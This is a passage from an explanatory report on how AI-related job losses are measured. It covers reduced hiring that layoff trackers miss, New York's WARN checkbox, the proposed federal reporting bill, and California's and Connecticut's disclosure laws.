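Other studies are just as divided. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may have started earlier, while Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew in more exposed sectors through 2024. Johnston and Makridis also found declines where AI could replace workers more directly, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

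The gap in the payroll data reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, growing by about 0.5 points a month. It grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months, or about 0.4 points a month. It should be widening faster if better AI systems were already replacing many more workers. Job postings don't show a sudden change either. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September.

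These figures cover only the first months in which companies could use the newest agents, and managers need time to change their hiring plans. The Danish study is strong evidence about chatbots in 2024 but weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The payroll and graduate studies are more informative about 2026, but their data end in the summer.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Layoff counts may miss AI's effect on employment. A company can also reduce its workforce by not hiring or by leaving posts empty when people quit, which layoff trackers don't count. This also avoids severance pay, WARN notices and bad publicity.

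Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers came from hiring. The rate at which young people left their jobs had fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If companies had been pushing young workers out of exposed jobs, the rate in those jobs should have risen relative to the rate in other jobs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that highly exposed firms in the UK also slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment how this would happen. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. California may be a partial exception. In unemployment insurance claims there, Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated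 workers in exposed jobs.

Suppose two software companies each employ 1,000 people and normally hire 120 a year to replace those who resign or retire. Both then decide that, with AI, they need only 920 people.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Resignations and retirements | 120 | 120 |
| Layoffs | 80 | 0 |
| Hires | 120 | 40 |
| Employees at the end | 920 | 920 |
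| Jobs a tracker would count | 80 | 0 |

AI has removed 80 jobs at each company, but a tracker would miss all of those at Company B.

Company B's approach also reduces the number of young employees by a larger percentage than the number of older ones, even if it treats every age group alike. Suppose it starts the year with 80 employees aged 22 to 25. During the year, 20 of them turn 26 and another 12 leave, so the company normally hires 32 people of that age to replace them. If it cuts hiring at all ages by two-thirds, it hires only about 11 people aged 22 to 25, and the group shrinks to 59, a fall of 26%. The number of older employees falls by about 6%, from 920 to 861.

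A fall in young workers' employment is weak evidence that AI is better at replacing beginners, because any slowdown in hiring would cause one. US employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people in general since 2022. That could hurt occupations exposed to AI more, since many of them require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar gaps between more and less exposed occupations among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, so the slowdown probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

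The number of missing jobs could be large compared with the trackers' totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. If employment of young workers in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the sample would have had up to about 60,000 more jobs (5 million × 10% × 57% × 21%). The sample covers only a small part of the US workforce. However, the estimate also counts people who found work in less exposed occupations, and some of the shortfall has causes other than AI. Trackers would have counted few of these jobs, because the shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring.

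## Laws that ask employers to report AI's role in layoffs

Layoff trackers rely on what companies choose to say in public. A reporting law requires every employer it covers to answer the same question about AI and send the answer to a government, so a company cannot avoid the subject by leaving it out of a press release. Lying is also riskier, because knowingly filing a false document with a government office is generally an offense.

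New York is the only state with more than a year of results, and no employer there is known to have said yes.

### New York's checkbox

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York employers would have to disclose in their WARN notices whether layoffs were related to AI, according to Clark and Foreman in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. The state's labor department added the question in March. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, then name the technology, according to National Law Review. That wording covers much more than AI, so a supermarket that replaces cashiers with self-checkout machines should tick the box too.

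New York's rule applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). The federal WARN Act starts at 100 employees, and New York's version can cover a layoff of as few as 25 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. Employers must file the form at least 90 days before a layoff, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

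More than 160 companies filed notices in New York in a little over a year, and National Law Review found that none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, though some had credited AI with efficiency gains elsewhere. Any company that filed there in that period and publicly blamed AI must therefore have left the box empty. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that still no company had answered yes. But it describes the period as the year since the change, so it may not cover the summer and autumn of 2026.

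### Why nobody has ticked the box

One possible reason is that automation has caused few layoffs in New York. Challenger's figures give a rough test. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 of about 1.17 million announced cuts to AI, or 4.7%. If 4.7% of the 160 companies had a reason to tick the box, seven or eight should have done so, and the chance of getting none would be tiny:

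(1 − 0.047)^160 ≈ 0.0005

The true share of companies is probably lower than 4.7%, because a few big employers account for many of the AI-attributed cuts. If it were 1%, there would still be about a 20% chance of getting no positive answers. AI could therefore have played a part in a small number of the layoffs despite this result.

New York's question covers both AI and the older kinds of automation that Challenger counts separately. It is harder to believe that no automation of any kind contributed to the layoffs than that AI did not contribute.

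The question may also be too narrow. A company that cut jobs to pay for data centers, or because customers had switched to an AI product, could honestly leave the box empty. A company that only expected AI to take over the work later could too, depending on how its lawyers read the form. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* describes the box as being for cuts "due to" technology, a stricter test than whether technology contributed. If employers read it that way, many layoffs with several causes would not be reported as technology-related.

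The third explanation is that employers are reluctant to check the box. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software to HR departments, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Leaving the box empty avoids that risk, and an empty box doesn't show whether the employer ignored the question or considered it and decided the answer was no. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

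The notices alone don't show which of these explanations is right. The state could learn more by asking the companies that publicly attributed layoffs to AI why they left the box empty. Until it does, the lack of positive answers is better evidence that the form works poorly than that few jobs were automated.

### The federal proposal

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require employers to report the number of layoffs due to AI, instead of just checking a box. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on November 5, 2025. It would cover publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The Secretary of Labor would have 180 days to write rules deciding which private companies to include, based on factors such as headcount and revenue.

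Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, each employer would report four numbers for its US operations:

- people it laid off, if the layoffs were "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work
- people it hired because it was adopting AI
- positions occupied in the previous quarter that it had decided not to fill because AI was doing the work
- people it was retraining because of AI

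The Department of Labor would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. If the act had been in force in 2026, figures for July through September would have come out by the end of November. They would not have been directly comparable with the 225,122 count, which includes cuts announced worldwide.

The count of unfilled positions would include jobs that disappear without a layoff, which trackers miss. It would not include jobs that a company never created because AI made them unnecessary, since nobody had held them.

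The bill defines AI layoffs more narrowly than most trackers do. It covers people whose own work AI has replaced or automated, so cuts that only free up money for AI would not count. The bill does not define "substantially", and it is unclear whether a company should count people whose work it expects AI to do next year. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting a wrong number.

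Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026, according to Giella. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### California, Connecticut and a second New York bill

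Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 951, on September 30, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds to the state's WARN rules, which cover layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days at sites that employ 75 or more. If AI or other automation caused such a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice must begin by stating that it is for a technology displacement. The employer must also give the number, occupation and location of the affected jobs, the tasks the technology will do, and the type of technology. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries every quarter.

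The act sets no start date, though Giella gives July 2027. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they set another date.

Earlier versions of the bill gave displaced workers at larger employers a first claim on other jobs at the company, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), and required a notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators dropped both provisions. Instead of the hiring notice, the department must report to legislators by January 1, 2028 on AI's effects on hiring. If companies mostly use AI to hire fewer people, as the payroll research suggests, California's notices will miss most of AI's effect on jobs.

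Connecticut's disclosure requirement is part of a broader law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Since October 1, 2026, employers that file a federal WARN notice in the state have had to disclose whether the layoffs "are related to" their use of AI or another technological change, as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings. According to another article in National Law Review, this covers AI as a contributing factor and applies to every WARN notice in the state. Employers should therefore have to state explicitly when layoffs are unrelated to AI or other technological change, which would fix one weakness of New York's checkbox. No results are known yet.

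New York's legislature also passed a more demanding bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees would report once a year on jobs lost to AI, jobs created because of it and positions left unfilled. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) explains that they would also report changes in working hours. This would reveal cases in which AI does a third of someone's work and the employer cuts the person's shifts instead of the job.

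Hochul had not signed the bill by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared. Giella's December overview does not include the bill.

### One layoff under four designs

Suppose a software company lays off 300 people at one site for three reasons. AI has taken over the work of 60 of them. The company cuts another 100, whose work AI doesn't do, to free up money for AI computing. The other 140 worked on a product whose sales have collapsed.

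| Design | Where it is used or proposed | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | New York's form, Connecticut | Yes, on a notice covering 300 people |
| Main reason | Challenger's monthly count | 300 cuts due to weak sales, or 300 due to AI |
| Count with a threshold | California | 60 jobs, or none |
| Count of positions | The federal bill | 60 layoffs |

The company is correct to answer yes, but it would give the same answer whether AI had replaced two people or all 300. Anyone who adds up the job cuts in notices marked yes will count 300 in either case.

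None of the laws asks employers for the main reason for a layoff. The answer would depend on how the person filing it grouped the reasons. In the 300-job example, weak sales is the largest of the three reasons, at 140 jobs, so none of the cuts would be attributed to AI. But if the filer treated paying for AI and replacing people with AI as one reason, it would cover 160 jobs, and all 300 cuts would be attributed to AI.

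California asks for a count only if AI caused a substantial part of the layoff. The act does not define "substantial", and the 60 jobs are 20% of the total. If the company decides that 20% is too little, its notice will not mention AI. The federal bill avoids this problem by applying the test to the people laid off, not to the layoff as a whole.

Counting positions is the best of these designs, but the count can overstate AI's effect. If a company reports cutting 60 jobs because of AI, but would have cut 20 of them anyway because of poor sales, AI reduced employment by only 40 jobs. The company may not know how many jobs it would have cut anyway, and a government cannot easily check.

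### Objections and replies

Employers mainly object that nobody can separate AI's role in a layoff from other causes. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, argued that economic conditions, budgets and reorganizations interact with technology adoption. Its letter appears in *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill. At the time, the bill covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or automation, and the group pointed out that none of New York's notices had attributed layoffs solely to AI.

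The New York result doesn't support this argument well, because employers only have to report on that form whether technology contributed. But the group was right about California's wording, and the committee's staff agreed that AI would probably never be the only cause of a layoff. The bill's author then accepted the looser standard of "in substantial part". The earlier wording would have applied to almost nobody, but employers still have to judge how much of a layoff AI caused.

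The group also complained that AI-related layoffs would carry duties that other layoffs of the same size would not. Legislators removed the heaviest of these, but a California company that names AI must still describe the jobs, the tasks and the technology in its notice, which a company that blames weak sales does not have to do. This is a problem for the data as well as for employers, because in a borderline case it is easier and less embarrassing to leave AI out.

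Penalties may do little to counter this. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged. Those include a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice, and the act sets no separate fine for a notice that wrongly leaves out AI. However, the state's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books and records in an investigation, which no tracker can do.

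The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill was premature, because Newsom had in May ordered a review of the state's WARN rules. Cost was a smaller issue. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimated that an earlier, broader version would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year after that.

Supporters reply that waiting also has drawbacks. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, called reliable local data the first step toward helping displaced workers. State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the bill, argued that without such data the government can respond only after people have lost their jobs. Representative Jacobs made a similar case for the federal bill, saying nobody yet knows when or how much AI will change the workforce.

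These are good reasons to collect the information, but employers may still report it badly. The federal bill and New York's second bill would help by requiring companies to report hires and unfilled positions as well as layoffs. Researchers could then compare a company's reported numbers with changes in its total headcount, and could more easily spot a company that reported no effect from AI while telling investors the opposite.
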